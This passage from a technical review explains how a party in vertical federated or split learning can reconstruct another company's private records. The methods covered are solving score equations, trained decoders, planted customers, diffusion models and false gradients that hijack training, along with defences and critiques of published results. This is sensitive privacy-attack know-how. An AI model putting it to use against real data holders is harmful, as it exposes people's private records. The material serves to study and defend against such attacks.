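The last row uses the limit that neither feature can exceed 1. If the second feature is at most 1, the first must be at least 0.75, and if the first is at most 1, the second must be at least 0.5. The possible records form a line segment from (0.75, 1) to (1, 0.5), and guessing its midpoint gives the smallest worst-case error. There are still infinitely many solutions, but the bank knows the first feature to within 0.125.

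With many features, the set of possible records has too many corners for the bank to find its exact centre, so the paper uses approximations. It proves that choosing the solution closest to 0.5 is never worse than always guessing 0.5, whatever the true record is. Considering only solutions within the known ranges is at least as good as choosing from all of them. Neither guarantee holds for the minimum-norm attack.

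The paper also gives an exact formula for the minimum-norm attack's average error. If r of the equations are independent, they fix the record in r directions and leave it free in the other d − r. The error per feature is

(1/d) · trace((I − A⁺A) K₀),

where A holds the coefficients of the equations, A⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and K₀ is the table of average products between the retailer's features. The matrix I − A⁺A keeps only the free directions. Whatever the weights turn out to be, the error lies between 1/d times the sum of the d − r smallest eigenvalues of K₀ and 1/d times the sum of the d − r largest. A retailer can calculate this range from its own data before it agrees to train a model, and it can calculate the exact error afterwards without seeing the bank's features.

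Adding features does not always increase the error per feature. Suppose the average squared value of the first feature is 1, of the second 1/4, of the third 1/9, and so on. These values add up to less than 1.65 however many features there are. With 100 features, the minimum-norm attack's error is therefore below 0.017, even if the bank has only one equation. This average is low because most features are nearly always close to zero, so it is a poor measure of whether the bank learned anything sensitive.

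### Using the bank's own features

An equation for one customer says nothing about the others, but the bank can connect them by assuming that customers with similar known features tend to have similar private ones. Luo and colleagues build this assumption into a neural network that they call a generative regression network. Training it takes four steps:

1. For each customer, the bank feeds the network its own features and some random numbers.
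2. The network outputs a guess at the retailer's features.
3. The bank puts the guess and its own features through the joint model and compares the resulting scores with the real ones.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference, and repeats this for all the customers it has scores for.

The bank needs many predictions from an unchanged model but no real private records. It could collect the predictions over weeks or months.

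Luo and colleagues increased the share of unknown features from 10% to 60% on four datasets. The attack's error rose for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, but even at 60% it was well below that of random guessing. Neural networks leaked the most. A random forest has no gradient, so the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate it.

They also removed parts of the attack one at a time on bank marketing data, with a logistic regression model and 40% of the features unknown:

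| Version of the attack | Error per feature |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.122 |
| No limit on how widely the guesses vary | 0.147 |
| No random inputs | 0.151 |
| No access to the bank's own features | 0.171 |
| No network, only matching the scores | 0.286 |
| Random guessing | 0.246 |

Comparing the attack with random guessing again makes it look stronger than it is. Luo and colleagues drew their random guesses either uniformly or from a bell curve around 0.5, but always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.16 to 0.18. The complete attack's error is a quarter to a third lower than that. Without the bank's own features, the attack does about as well as guessing 0.5, so most of the gain comes from correlations between the two companies' data. These errors are averages, and features that correlate more strongly with the bank's features and the model's scores had lower errors. For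 example, a bank that knows someone's income can estimate their deposit better than their shopping habits.

The attack in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) does not need many predictions. The bank starts by guessing zero for each of one customer's private features, computes the scores this guess would give, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring them closer to the real ones. This works for any model with a usable gradient. On logistic regression, it recovered the features exactly under the same condition, d ≤ k − 1. With 90% of the features unknown, its error was a half to a third of the minimum-norm attack's on two datasets. According to *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, most of this improvement comes from keeping the guesses between 0 and 1.

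On neural networks with two small hidden layers, the error was close to zero when the retailer held at most 10% of the features. It grew with the retailer's share and with each extra hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a separate classifier puts a reconstructed record in the same class as the real one. A reconstruction can pass this test with most of its values wrong. They caution that their results do not amount to a complete defeat of privacy.

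### How realistic are known weights?

Luo and colleagues expect the retailer to share its weights for the reasons given earlier, but Jiang and colleagues think it may refuse, to protect its data and intellectual property. Both argue from what companies would want, not from a survey of deployed systems. Known weights seem plausible for a simple model that a bank must explain to customers, but much less plausible for a neural network whose weights explain little.

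A retailer that keeps its weights secret may still be vulnerable if the bank has auxiliary data. Jiang and colleagues assume that the bank has a few complete records, perhaps from employees who are customers of both companies, along with their scores. The bank trains a substitute for the retailer's bottom model until it reproduces these scores, then uses the substitute to attack other customers' data.

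They estimate how many records this takes by counting equations and unknowns again, this time with the weights as the unknowns. Each record gives k scores, and logistic regression has k·d unknown weights, so d records should be enough. For a neural network, the estimate is the number of weights divided by k. One of their networks has 36 inputs, two hidden layers of eight units and six outputs, which makes about 400 weights and an estimate of 67 records.

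In the experiments, a quarter of the estimated number of records gave errors close to those with known weights. That was fewer than ten for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for neural networks. The bank did not need to know the exact structure of the bottom model. When the real model had two hidden layers, substitutes with one or two worked about equally well, while a logistic regression substitute did worse.

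Jiang and colleagues also tried invented records with random values, which gave less accurate reconstructions, though still better than random guessing. As with the earlier queries, the bank would have to get the retailer to run its model on customers who do not exist.

If the retailer has only one feature, the bank may not need any records, because it can use the customers at the two ends of the range. After the bank subtracts its own share, it has v = wx + b for each customer, where x is the retailer's feature and w and b are unknown. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* proves that the bank doesn't need to know the signs of w and b if it knows they are the same. In that case, if v ranges from 3.2 to 4.0, the bank assigns 0 to the lowest and 1 to the highest, and a customer with v = 3.6 gets 0.5. In a test on the employment variation rate, an economic indicator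 in the bank marketing data, the average error approached zero within 100 predictions.

If w and b have opposite signs and v has both positive and negative values, the method cannot distinguish x from 1 − x. The bank might be able to tell which is correct from public statistics, for example by checking which version gives a plausible average age.

The same paper also suggests that the retailer could disclose false weights, made by multiplying the true ones by the inverse of a secret orthogonal matrix H. A bank using them would reconstruct Hx instead of x. The scores stay the same, but the protection fails if the bank learns H. It also defeats the purpose of sharing the weights, since a bank cannot explain its decisions with weights that belong to different features.

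### Changing the scores

Equations built from scores are sensitive to rounding. Rounding the three scores in the deposit example to one decimal turns the smallest into 0, which has no logarithm. With two decimals, the bank would still estimate a deposit of about 8,218 and a shopping figure of 2.1. In Luo and colleagues' tests, rounding to one decimal made the minimum-norm attack worse than random guessing, while rounding to three decimals barely affected it. The generative network performed about as well on rounded scores as on exact ones. Jiang and colleagues found that releasing only the predicted class sharply reduced their attack's success without changing the model's accuracy.

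Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025, *PRIVEE*) try to keep more of the information in the scores. They assume that a trusted coordinator computes the k scores and alters them before the bank sees them. The coordinator divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal intervals and draws a random number u for each score, from the highest interval for the largest score, the next highest for the second largest, and so on. It then multiplies each score by 1 + σu, where σ sets the strength of the change, and subtracts 2/k. Larger scores get larger multipliers, so the order of the classes, and therefore the predicted class, never changes. The calculation takes 1.6 milliseconds for ten classes.

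In the tests at the 50% setting, the reported error of the generative attack rose from 0.10 to 20.5 on images of handwritten digits, from 0.13 to 16.1 on the motor data, and from 0.23 to 6.5 on census data. The error of the attack by Jiang and colleagues rose from 0.03 to 22.1 on the digits.

These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of lost information about private features. Madabushi and colleagues say the second attack keeps its guesses between 0 and 1, so the error could never exceed 1 for features on that scale. In their appendix, they call the same figures errors in the confidence scores. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25 on features between 0 and 1, so an attacker with an error of 20 would do better to ignore the scores. An error that large suggests the attack failed to account for the altered scores.

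The bank can account for them. Madabushi and colleagues assume that it knows the method and σ, and it can work out which interval each u came from by the order of the released scores. In the deposit example, suppose σ = 4.8, one of the strengths they use, and the coordinator draws u values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The bank receives 3.95, −0.42 and −0.57. It adds back 2/3 and divides each result by the multiplier for the middle of its interval, which gives 0.92, 0.07 and 0.05. Solving the equations with these scores gives a deposit of about 8,800 and a shopping figure of 0.5. The shopping figure is useless, but the deposit is only 10% too high. Madabushi and colleagues left the equation-solving attack out of their tests because it needs the original scores.

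Madabushi and colleagues show that repeated requests weaken the defence. The coordinator draws new random numbers for each request, so the bank can request the same customer's scores many times and keep the smallest value it receives for each class. That value approaches the value for the bottom of the interval, which the bank knows. The expected error after T requests is proportional to 1/(T + 1). For the largest score in the example, it falls from about 0.17 after one request to 0.003 after 99. They recommend limiting repeated requests.

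PRIVEE preserves the order of the classes for each customer, but not the order of customers. This is a problem for a bank that can approve only some applications and needs to compare applicants, and accuracy does not measure it. With two classes and σ = 4.8, the multiplier for the larger score can be anything from 3.4 to 5.8, so an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying can receive a higher released score than one with a 90% chance.

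## Can a trained decoder recover images and records from neural-network embeddings?

The attacks described so far rely on a simple bottom model or on knowing its weights. If the bottom model has several nonlinear layers and its weights are secret, the bank has no equation to solve. But with enough pairs of records and the embeddings they produced, it can train a second neural network, called a decoder, to turn embeddings back into records.

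He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, introduced this attack in a setting close to vertical learning. A phone runs the first few layers of a network and a cloud server runs the rest, so the server receives embeddings and never the photograph. He and colleagues asked what an honest-but-curious server could recover, and gave a method for each of three levels of knowledge:

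- A server that knows the phone's weights adjusts a guessed image until its embedding matches the real one. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels steers the guess towards smooth, natural-looking images.
- A server that can only query the phone's layers sends in its own images, records the embeddings and trains a decoder on the pairs.
- A server that cannot query builds an imitation of the phone's layers and then applies the first method to the imitation.

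They tested these methods on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They report accurate recovery even in the third setting, though the server still has to know what kind of images to expect.

### How the bank gets its examples

For the bank, a decoder attack has three steps:

1. It collects records in the retailer's format, together with the embeddings that the retailer's bottom model produces for them.
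2. It trains the decoder. The decoder takes an embedding and outputs a guess at the record, and the bank adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the squared error over all the pairs.
3. It feeds the embeddings of its other customers into the decoder, which outputs a guess for each.

The last step takes almost no computation per customer. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) calls such attacks learning-based, in contrast to optimisation-based attacks, which search for the input behind each embedding separately.

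The first step, getting pairs of records and embeddings, is the hardest. The bank may know some real records or be able to query the retailer's model. Otherwise, it can train a substitute for the retailer's bottom model. It holds the top model fixed, feeds auxiliary records into the substitute, and adjusts the substitute until the top model predicts the right labels. The bank can then produce one pair for each auxiliary record.

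*LightSplit* (2026) reviews attacks of this kind on split learning, where one party holds the features and a server runs the upper layers. The attack SDAR uses auxiliary data to train a substitute for the bottom model against the server's fixed top model. This works because the top model was trained alongside the real bottom model and retains information about the private data. SDAR follows the protocol, yet its reconstructions are as good as those of an older attack that sends false gradients. Another attack, UnSplit, needs only the structure of the bottom model and no auxiliary data. It alternates between improving a copy of that model and improving its estimate of the input. A malicious bank could also use attacks such as the one in *URVFL* (2024), which evades existing methods for detecting malicious behaviour.

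A decoder that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the records that fit an embedding. Suppose a customer's embedding fits spending figures of 0.2 and 0.8 equally well. The decoder outputs 0.5, which is wrong in both cases but has the lowest expected error. For a category, the decoder's outputs work roughly like probabilities, and the bank picks the highest. Averaging therefore does little harm to categories but blurs images.

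### Planting customers

Ordinary prediction requests do not let the bank query the retailer's model with records of its choice. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021) described how the bank could instead register as a customer of the retailer and make purchases. The bank knows what its planted customers bought, and it receives their embeddings along with everyone else's after the two companies match their customer lists. It could also intercept some of the retailer's real records.

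The attacker in the study controls the top model, follows the protocol and does not know the bottom model's weights. It can train its decoder in two ways. A static attack uses only the embeddings from one round of training, so every pair comes from the same weights. An adaptive attack keeps training the decoder as new embeddings arrive, so it has more pairs, but the bottom model changes between them.

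Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested both on four datasets:

- In a set of 197,324 shopping records with 600 yes-or-no columns, each party held 300. With under 1% of the records planted, the attacker found over 90% of the 1s in the victim's columns. Random guessing would find half.
- In a census table, the attacker inferred one category with 15 options. It was wrong for between 1.1% and 1.9% of people, against 93% for random guessing.
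- In a set of photographs with questions about them, the attacker predicted which of about 90 kinds of object each photograph showed. With 5% of the records, it found nearly half of the objects. Random guessing would find almost none, because each object is rare.
- In a table of card transactions, the attacker estimated a single numerical column.

An attacker who answered "1" for every shopping column would also find all the 1s, so the first figure has to be checked against false alarms. A version with three companies allows that check. The attacker planted 1% of the records and attacked two victims with 200 columns each. It got 6.5% and 5.1% of the values wrong and found 93% and 89% of the 1s.

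Even one per cent of the shopping table is nearly 2,000 customers. Registering that many false shoppers would cost money and might attract attention, and intercepting that many real records would itself be a serious breach.

The adaptive attack usually did better than the static one, especially with few planted records, because it could use pairs from many rounds. On the census table, however, the static attack had the lower error rate, 1.3% against 1.9% at a batch size of 32. Larger batches hide individual inner products better, as an earlier section showed, but they helped both attacks because more planted customers then appear in the same round, which gives the decoder more examples from the same weights. On the shopping data, the static attack got slightly worse as training went on, which suggests that the embeddings became less revealing. The study scores the attack at the point in training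 when it works best. A retailer should plan for that case, because a bank could find that point by testing the decoder on planted customers it had left out of the decoder's training.

In *HFIA*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for two-party vertical learning with a split neural network. The attacker, the host that runs the server, had auxiliary data amounting to less than 1% of the total and inferred sensitive features with up to 99% accuracy before training had finished. A retailer that checked for leaks only after training would be too late. The 99% is the best result, and accuracy can be high for a feature that nearly everyone shares.

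Dong and colleagues also report the attack's macro-AUC, which is harder to inflate in this way. It measures how well the attacker ranks people by each feature value, and guessing scores 50%. Their defence adds noise that the retailer tunes against its own simulated attacker. The noise lowers the macro-AUC by over 20%, to about 60%, and reduces the joint model's performance by less than 5%.

### Four attackers with different resources

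Yang and colleagues compared several ways of getting pairs in one study. Each party's bottom model had three layers with a nonlinear function between them, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse. They trained the joint model on 80% of each table and attacked the remaining 20%. Their four attackers differ in what they have:

- The first can query the retailer's model and has records from the same population.
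- The second has such records but cannot query, so it trains a substitute for the bottom model with the top model's help.
- The third can query but has no records, so it invents them from the column headings. It picks a random option for each category and a random value within a plausible range for each number.
- The fourth has neither, only a few leaked records that the retailer used in training.

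The next table gives the percentage of values each attacker recovered. A number counts as correct if its error is at most a tenth of the data column's range. The last column of the table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstructed and original photographs, where 1 means identical.

| Attack | Bank marketing | Census | Credit cards | CIFAR-10 (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and similar records | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 0.85 |
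| Similar records only | 95.7 | 80.8 | 96.0 | 0.89 |
| Queries with invented records | 66.2 | 94.8 | 44.3 | 0.58 |
| Leaked records | 90.1 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 0.81 |
| Ginver, an earlier attack with queries | 78.2 | 80.9 | 69.4 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, substitute model | 55.9 | 18.9 | 41.1 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, generative network | 30.2 | 41.1 | 53.8 | – |
| Random guessing | 21.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 | – |

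The first row is the strongest evidence that nonlinear layers and secret weights do not protect tabular data. The attacker recovered nearly every value from a three-layer model without seeing its weights.

The comparison with earlier attacks is less informative because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the attacks make different assumptions. Luo and colleagues designed their network for prediction scores. Several other attacks came from horizontal learning and use gradients, which lose most of their usefulness at the study's batch size of 64. Ginver is the closest match to the attacker that queries with invented records, and it did better on two of the three tables.

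Random guessing is also a weak baseline. When Vero and colleagues guessed common values more often on census data, they scored far above 11%. The tolerance for numbers makes the problem worse. More than nine in ten people in the census table have no capital gains, so an attacker who always answered zero would get that column right for nearly everyone. The 98% scores are too high to come from informed guessing, but the 73% for leaked records on the census table may be only a modest improvement over it.

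The substitute model's results are harder to explain. With only two classes, many different bottom models would lead the top model to the right predictions, and there is no obvious reason for the substitute to represent marital status in the same way as the real one. On photographs, the substitute even gave better reconstructions than queries to the real model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. Information about the private data retained in the top model, which SDAR exploits, might also help. Neither explanation shows why the substitute would outperform the real model, so the result needs to be independently repeated before a retailer relies on it or dismisses it.

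#### Categories, numbers and invented records

Categories were easier to recover than numbers in most of these tests. The gap was widest when the attacker used invented records. On the credit card data, that attacker got 75% of the categories right but only 27% of the numbers. An attacker can invent plausible categories from the list of options alone, but has to know how incomes are distributed to invent plausible incomes.

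Yang and colleagues tested how much the headings helped the decoder by replacing the invented records with uniform random numbers. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.1% on the census table, from 66.2% to 27.2% on the bank data, and from 44.3% to 14.4% on the credit card data, which is the level of random guessing. The change made little difference for photographs, with an SSIM of 0.58 against 0.56. A retailer that shares its column names and ranges so that the bank can explain its model therefore also helps the bank train a decoder.

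The decoder for photographs can be trained on few leaked images. The SSIM of its reconstructions was 0.74 with eight leaked images and 0.81 with 64. The decoder is convolutional, so it applies the same small calculation at every position in the embedding, and each image provides over a hundred training examples, one per position. A table lacks this repetition, since a rule for decoding age does not help decode marital status.

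More auxiliary records also improved the attacks that used them. The auxiliary sets ranged from 0.25% of the training data, which would be about 65 people for the census table, to 25%. Changing the retailer's share of the columns from 10% to 90% mattered less, and every attack except the one with invented records generally stayed above 60% accuracy.

### Why a photograph needs fewer equations than pixels

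A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. For two reasons, an attacker does not need 3,072 equations to recover each photograph, although a retailer might expect that.

Embeddings are often longer than the input. In the photograph test by Yang and colleagues, the victim held half of each image, which is 1,536 values. The layers they list would turn these into 64 grids of 16 × 8 numbers, or 8,192 in all, giving the attacker more than five numbers for every value it wants to recover.

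The second reason applies even when the embedding is shorter. Natural data vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. A category with 50 options takes up 50 inputs but describes a single choice. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, which is why a JPEG file can be a small fraction of the size of the raw pixels with little visible difference. If the data vary along k directions, a number called the intrinsic dimension, then slightly more than 2k well-chosen measurements are generally enough to tell any two records apart, however many coordinates the records have.

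Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics from the 2000s, makes this precise for data that are sparse, meaning that most of the numbers are zero. Suppose a retailer sells four products and records how many of each a customer bought. It sends the bank two numbers, the total quantity and the sum of each quantity times its product number. For one customer it sends 4 and 12. The bank has two equations and four unknowns:

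x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 4
x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ = 12.

Infinitely many records fit these two numbers, including two units of product 2 and two of product 4. Luo and colleagues would choose the solution closest to zero, which is (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). But if the bank knows that each customer buys only one product, the first number is the quantity and the second divided by the first is the product number, so this customer bought four units of product 3. Two numbers would still be enough if the retailer sold a thousand products.

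If a record has d numbers of which at most s are nonzero, then about

s · ln(d/s)

random measurements, times a modest constant, are enough to recover it, and fast methods exist for doing so. With d = 3,072 and s = 100, this is about 340 times the constant. The zeros do not have to be in the raw record. A photograph has few zero pixels, but after a suitable change of coordinates, such as the one JPEG uses, most of its numbers are close to zero, and the same argument applies.

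Compressed sensing assumes that the attacker knows the weights and the coordinates in which the data are sparse. A decoder has to learn both from its training pairs, so those pairs must resemble the victim's data. Unlike random measurements, a bottom model may also have learned to discard part of its input, and no decoder can recover details that do not affect the embedding. The theory therefore explains how recovery from few measurements can succeed but does not guarantee it for a particular network.

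It also shows why the infinite-solutions theorem gives so little protection here. Rotating a photograph's 3,072 values by an arbitrary orthogonal matrix almost always turns it into something like television static. The rotated images still fit the messages, but a decoder trained on photographs is unlikely to output them.

### Deeper cuts and diffusion models

If the attacker's knowledge of natural images makes up for missing measurements, better knowledge should help most when the embedding has lost most. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, tested this with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, it generates a new, realistic picture. Lei and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public model, and added a correction at each step:

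1. The attacker estimates what the finished picture will look like.
2. It computes the embedding of that estimate and compares it with the victim's.
3. It nudges the picture in the direction that brings the two embeddings closer, then removes more noise.

The attacker must know the bottom model's weights to do this. Lei and colleagues consider that increasingly realistic, because many companies use large public image models without changing them. If a clinic used one as its bottom model, the active party would have access to the weights without the clinic sending them.

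They attacked CLIP, a widely used image model, at several depths. The table below shows multi-scale SSIM, which compares images at several resolutions, averaged over ten images from each of three collections.

| Attack | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a smoothness penalty (He and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Decoder | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
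| Diffusion | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Diffusion model trained only on bedrooms | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Every attack reconstructs the image less accurately at deeper layers, but the decline is slow for the decoder and the diffusion model. The embedding stays the same length throughout this network. CLIP divides the image into 196 patches and keeps 768 numbers for each, which in total equals the number of colour values in the image. The network represents the image differently at each depth, and the deeper layers keep less of its fine detail.

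The last row shows how much the attacker's prior knowledge of images matters. Near the input, a model trained only on bedrooms did as well as one trained on all kinds of pictures, because the embedding determines nearly the whole image. At layer 12, the bedroom model scored 0.40 and the general model scored 0.67.

The plain decoder has the highest scores in the table, but its images look worse than the diffusion model's. At layer 12, similarity to the originals, as measured by a separate vision network, was 0.67 out of 1 for the decoder's images and 0.93 for the diffusion images. The decoder outputs a blurred average, which scores well on SSIM, while the diffusion model produces one sharp picture. Starting the diffusion from the decoder's output combined most of the advantages of both, with 0.73 on SSIM and 0.95 on the vision network's measure. But a sharp picture may also contain invented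 detail, so a realistic face may not be the right person's.

A bank trying to reconstruct a retailer's table would have no pretrained model comparable to Stable Diffusion. Photographs of different things share edges, textures and lighting, but one company's columns have little in common with another's.

### Short embeddings

Long embeddings make recovery easier in the tests above, so a retailer might hope that short ones are safe. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Its system is not vertical learning, but it also exchanges embeddings between devices, which have separately trained models and cooperate on a prediction. Each device converts an image into a consensus embedding, a list of 256 numbers in a common format, and the other devices make their own predictions from it. A CIFAR-10 image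 has about twelve times as many colour values.

The attacker is one of the participants. All the devices share a set of unlabelled images, which they use to agree on the common format, so the attacker can train a decoder on pairs of images and embeddings without making any queries. The reconstructions were poor, with an SSIM below 0.17, and none clearly revealed what the original showed. The typical error per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.20 and 0.23. Always guessing the average colour would give an error of about 0.25, so the decoder had learned very little.

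This attacker had good data but a weak method. It minimised pixel error, which favours blurred averages, and had no generative model of photographs. The decoder also failed on the devices' internal features, which the protocol never sends. Some of these came from CLIP, the family of models that Lei and colleagues inverted. Lei's attacker had the weights and a vector for every patch, so the two tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a stronger attack might recover more. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a fuller analysis of attacks to future work.

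An embedding can also reveal private content when the pictures reconstructed from it are poor. In one test, three devices had learned categories that did not overlap, so each had to rely on the others to recognise most images. Together they named the right category for 94% of CIFAR-10 images. The consensus embedding therefore revealed the image's category to the other devices, as its designers intended. That category would be sensitive if it were a diagnosis.

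#### A comparison with stored documents

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) succeeded in inverting embeddings with a similar degree of compression. Some search engines store each page of a document as a list of vectors, one for each square of 32 × 32 pixels. They reduce each square, which is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, to 320 numbers. Because people can't read a page directly from these vectors, companies may treat them as less sensitive than the page and store them with an outside provider.

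The attacker has only the stored vectors. It first identifies which of 13 public models produced them, and it was right in all 26,000 trials. It can then run that model on public documents to make as many pairs of pages and vectors as it likes. Liu, Zhang and Xiao used 682,818 pages. They trained a generative model, related to diffusion, to draw pages that fit the vectors, because a decoder that minimises pixel error would blur every letter the vectors leave uncertain.

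On 2,000 pages from other sources, the reconstructions contained 47% of the original words. An attacker who returned the most similar page from the training data would recover 23%, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. For numbers, names and acronyms, the figures were 45% and 15%. In one statistical table, 59 of 60 numbers were correct. When the search engine used a reconstructed page as a query, it ranked the original first among 19,252 pages in 98% of cases.

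The attacker cannot tell directly which words in a reconstruction are real and which the model made up. But most of the text shared by two reconstructions of the same page is in the original, so an attacker could generate several and keep what they have in common, much as Vero and colleagues did with tables.

The attack's success depended heavily on what the provider stored. Merging similar vectors cut the average page from 1,241 vectors to 413 while the search engine kept 99% of its quality. The share of recovered words fell to 8%, below the 23% available without any reconstruction. Liu, Zhang and Xiao did not try to locate the merged vectors on the page, so a better attack might recover more. Storing the vectors in random order also cut the share to 8%, but a model that restored the order brought it back to 23% and identified 94% of the pages. On a second search engine with a different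 encoder, the attack recovered only 8% of the words, though it still identified 70% of the pages. The difference in training data does not explain the gap, because the attack on the first engine worked just as well with the smaller set.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes a common assumption that text embeddings, too, can't be turned back into the original data, because they keep a text's meaning and discard its wording. But according to Liu, Zhang and Xiao, a 2023 attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of one).

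These attackers can generate as many pairs of inputs and embeddings as they need because the encoder is public. A bank in vertical learning usually has to get its pairs from planted customers, leaked records or a substitute model, because the retailer's bottom model is private and changes throughout training. If the retailer uses a public encoder without changing it, the bank can generate pairs as freely as these attackers do.

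## What can a dishonest party gain by steering the training?

A bank that follows the protocol has to work with whatever bottom model the retailer ends up with, and it struggles to get pairs of records and embeddings from that private model. By breaking the protocol, the bank can change the model itself, because the retailer updates its weights with whatever gradients the bank sends. The retailer has neither the labels nor the top model, so it can't check these gradients. The bank can therefore send false gradients that train the retailer's model to produce embeddings the bank already knows how to decode.

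Suppose the retailer has two features per customer, spending and returns, and sends z = θ·x with θ = (0.4, 0.3). The bank wants z to equal spending, and it has planted two customers with the records (1, 0) and (0, 1). It receives 0.4 for the first customer and sends back g = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. It receives 0.3 for the second and sends back g = 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one update per customer, the retailer's weights become (0.7, 0.15). Each round halves the remaining distance to (1, 0), so after ten rounds the weights are about (0.999, 0.000). From then on, the retailer sends the bank every customer's spending.

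### Hijacking with similar records

The bank may not know any of the retailer's records. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed that similar records can be enough. They studied split learning, in which the client plays the retailer's part and the server plays the bank's. Their server knows neither the structure nor the weights of the client's layers, but it has, for example, photographs of other people's faces. In each round of their feature-space hijacking attack, the server does three things:

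1. It trains its own encoder and decoder on the similar records, so that the decoder can turn the encoder's embeddings back into records.
2. It trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the encoder's embeddings from the client's.
3. It sends the client gradients that make the client's embeddings harder to tell from the encoder's.

When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the client's embeddings from the encoder's, the server feeds the client's embeddings to its own decoder. The discriminator compares whole collections of embeddings, so the training doesn't guarantee that the client's network gives a particular face the same embedding the encoder would. In the experiments, matching the collections was still enough for the decoder to reconstruct the faces.

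The attack reconstructed handwritten digits and pictures of clothing accurately within 1,000 rounds, and celebrity faces after about 3,000. Cutting the network at a deeper layer slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. The server's example records did not have to closely resemble the client's. With only celebrity photographs as examples, the server also reconstructed pictures of infants and black-and-white pictures from another collection. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the server's examples, the error on that digit was only slightly higher, except for 0. By steering the client's network towards revealing a single attribute, they also inferred gender with over 90% accuracy.

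### False gradients in vertical learning

*Active Gradient Manipulation for Privacy Breaching in Vertical Federated Learning* (Jeter, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks by an active party that does not know the other parties' models. In the known-records attack, the active party already has between 50 and 3,000 of the training records. It trains a decoder on them and sends back the gradient of the reconstruction error, as the bank did with its two planted customers. In the generator attack, it knows only how the data are distributed. It trains a generator to turn embeddings into complete records, fills in the columns it holds, and uses a discriminator to make the results more realistic.

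On a US census table with 68 categorical features, the generator attack recovered about 99% of the values when the attacker held half the features. The known-records attack needed about 3,000 records to do as well. When the attacker held only 14 features, the generator attack still recovered 95.9% of the values in the other 54.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Jeter and colleagues encoded the 68 categories as 396 columns of 0s and 1s, and their accuracy and error figures for the generator attack match if accuracy means the share of correct columns. An attacker who answered 0 everywhere would then score about 83%. A wrong category usually makes two columns wrong, so 95.9% of columns is roughly 88% of categories. With two or four passive parties, the known-records attack scored about 86%, barely better than answering 0 everywhere.

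The image tests are better evidence that steering helps. With the same number of known images, the known-records attack did much better than a passive decoder, whose CIFAR-10 reconstructions were hardly recognisable even with 2,000 images. The generator attack did best on CIFAR-10, but its listed settings include 50,000 images, so more data may explain some of its lead.

### Why the infinite-solutions theorem does not prevent this

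The theorem of Ye and colleagues also covers a malicious bank, but its proof does not apply to the example with two planted customers, where the bottom model is linear and the bank ends up with everyone's spending. The proof compares the real retailer with an imaginary one whose records are all rotated, including those of the planted customers. The bank knows what those two customers bought, so it can rule out the imaginary retailer.

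Similar records also help the attacker rule out rotated data, but less directly. A rotated population usually looks wrong, for instance because a column of 0s and 1s turns into a column of fractions. If it looked the same, the discriminator could not detect the rotation and the decoder might return rotated records. Jeter and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' version of the theorem as ruling out exact recovery "without additional information", and their own attacks use such information.

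The rotation argument also applies to many deeper models, so the nonlinear layers in these experiments matter less than they might seem. It does not apply to the convolutional models used in many of the image tests.

Steering the training also helps a bank with no outside knowledge, though the bank can recover only a rotated copy of the data. An honest bank has to separate the inner products that a large batch mixes together, but a malicious bank can send a gradient of zero for every customer except one, which reduces the problem to the simple case of a batch of one. A retailer that looked at the gradients it received would easily notice all the zeros.

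### Catching a hijacker

Feature-space hijacking replaces the agreed task with one that ignores the labels. The gradients sent to the retailer therefore no longer depend on whether a customer repaid or defaulted, as they would in honest training.

*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) detects a hijacking server by having the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. An honest server returns unusual gradients for that batch, because the labels contradict what the model has learned, while a hijacker's gradients look the same as usual. The method caught the hijacker in all 100 runs on each of four image datasets. Its most cautious rule falsely accused an honest server in no runs on the two simplest datasets, 2% of runs on CIFAR-10, and 11% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories. That rule needed more than half of the first pass through the data to detect the attack.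 A faster rule stopped the attacker before it had recovered much more than noise, but falsely accused 90% of honest servers on CIFAR-100.

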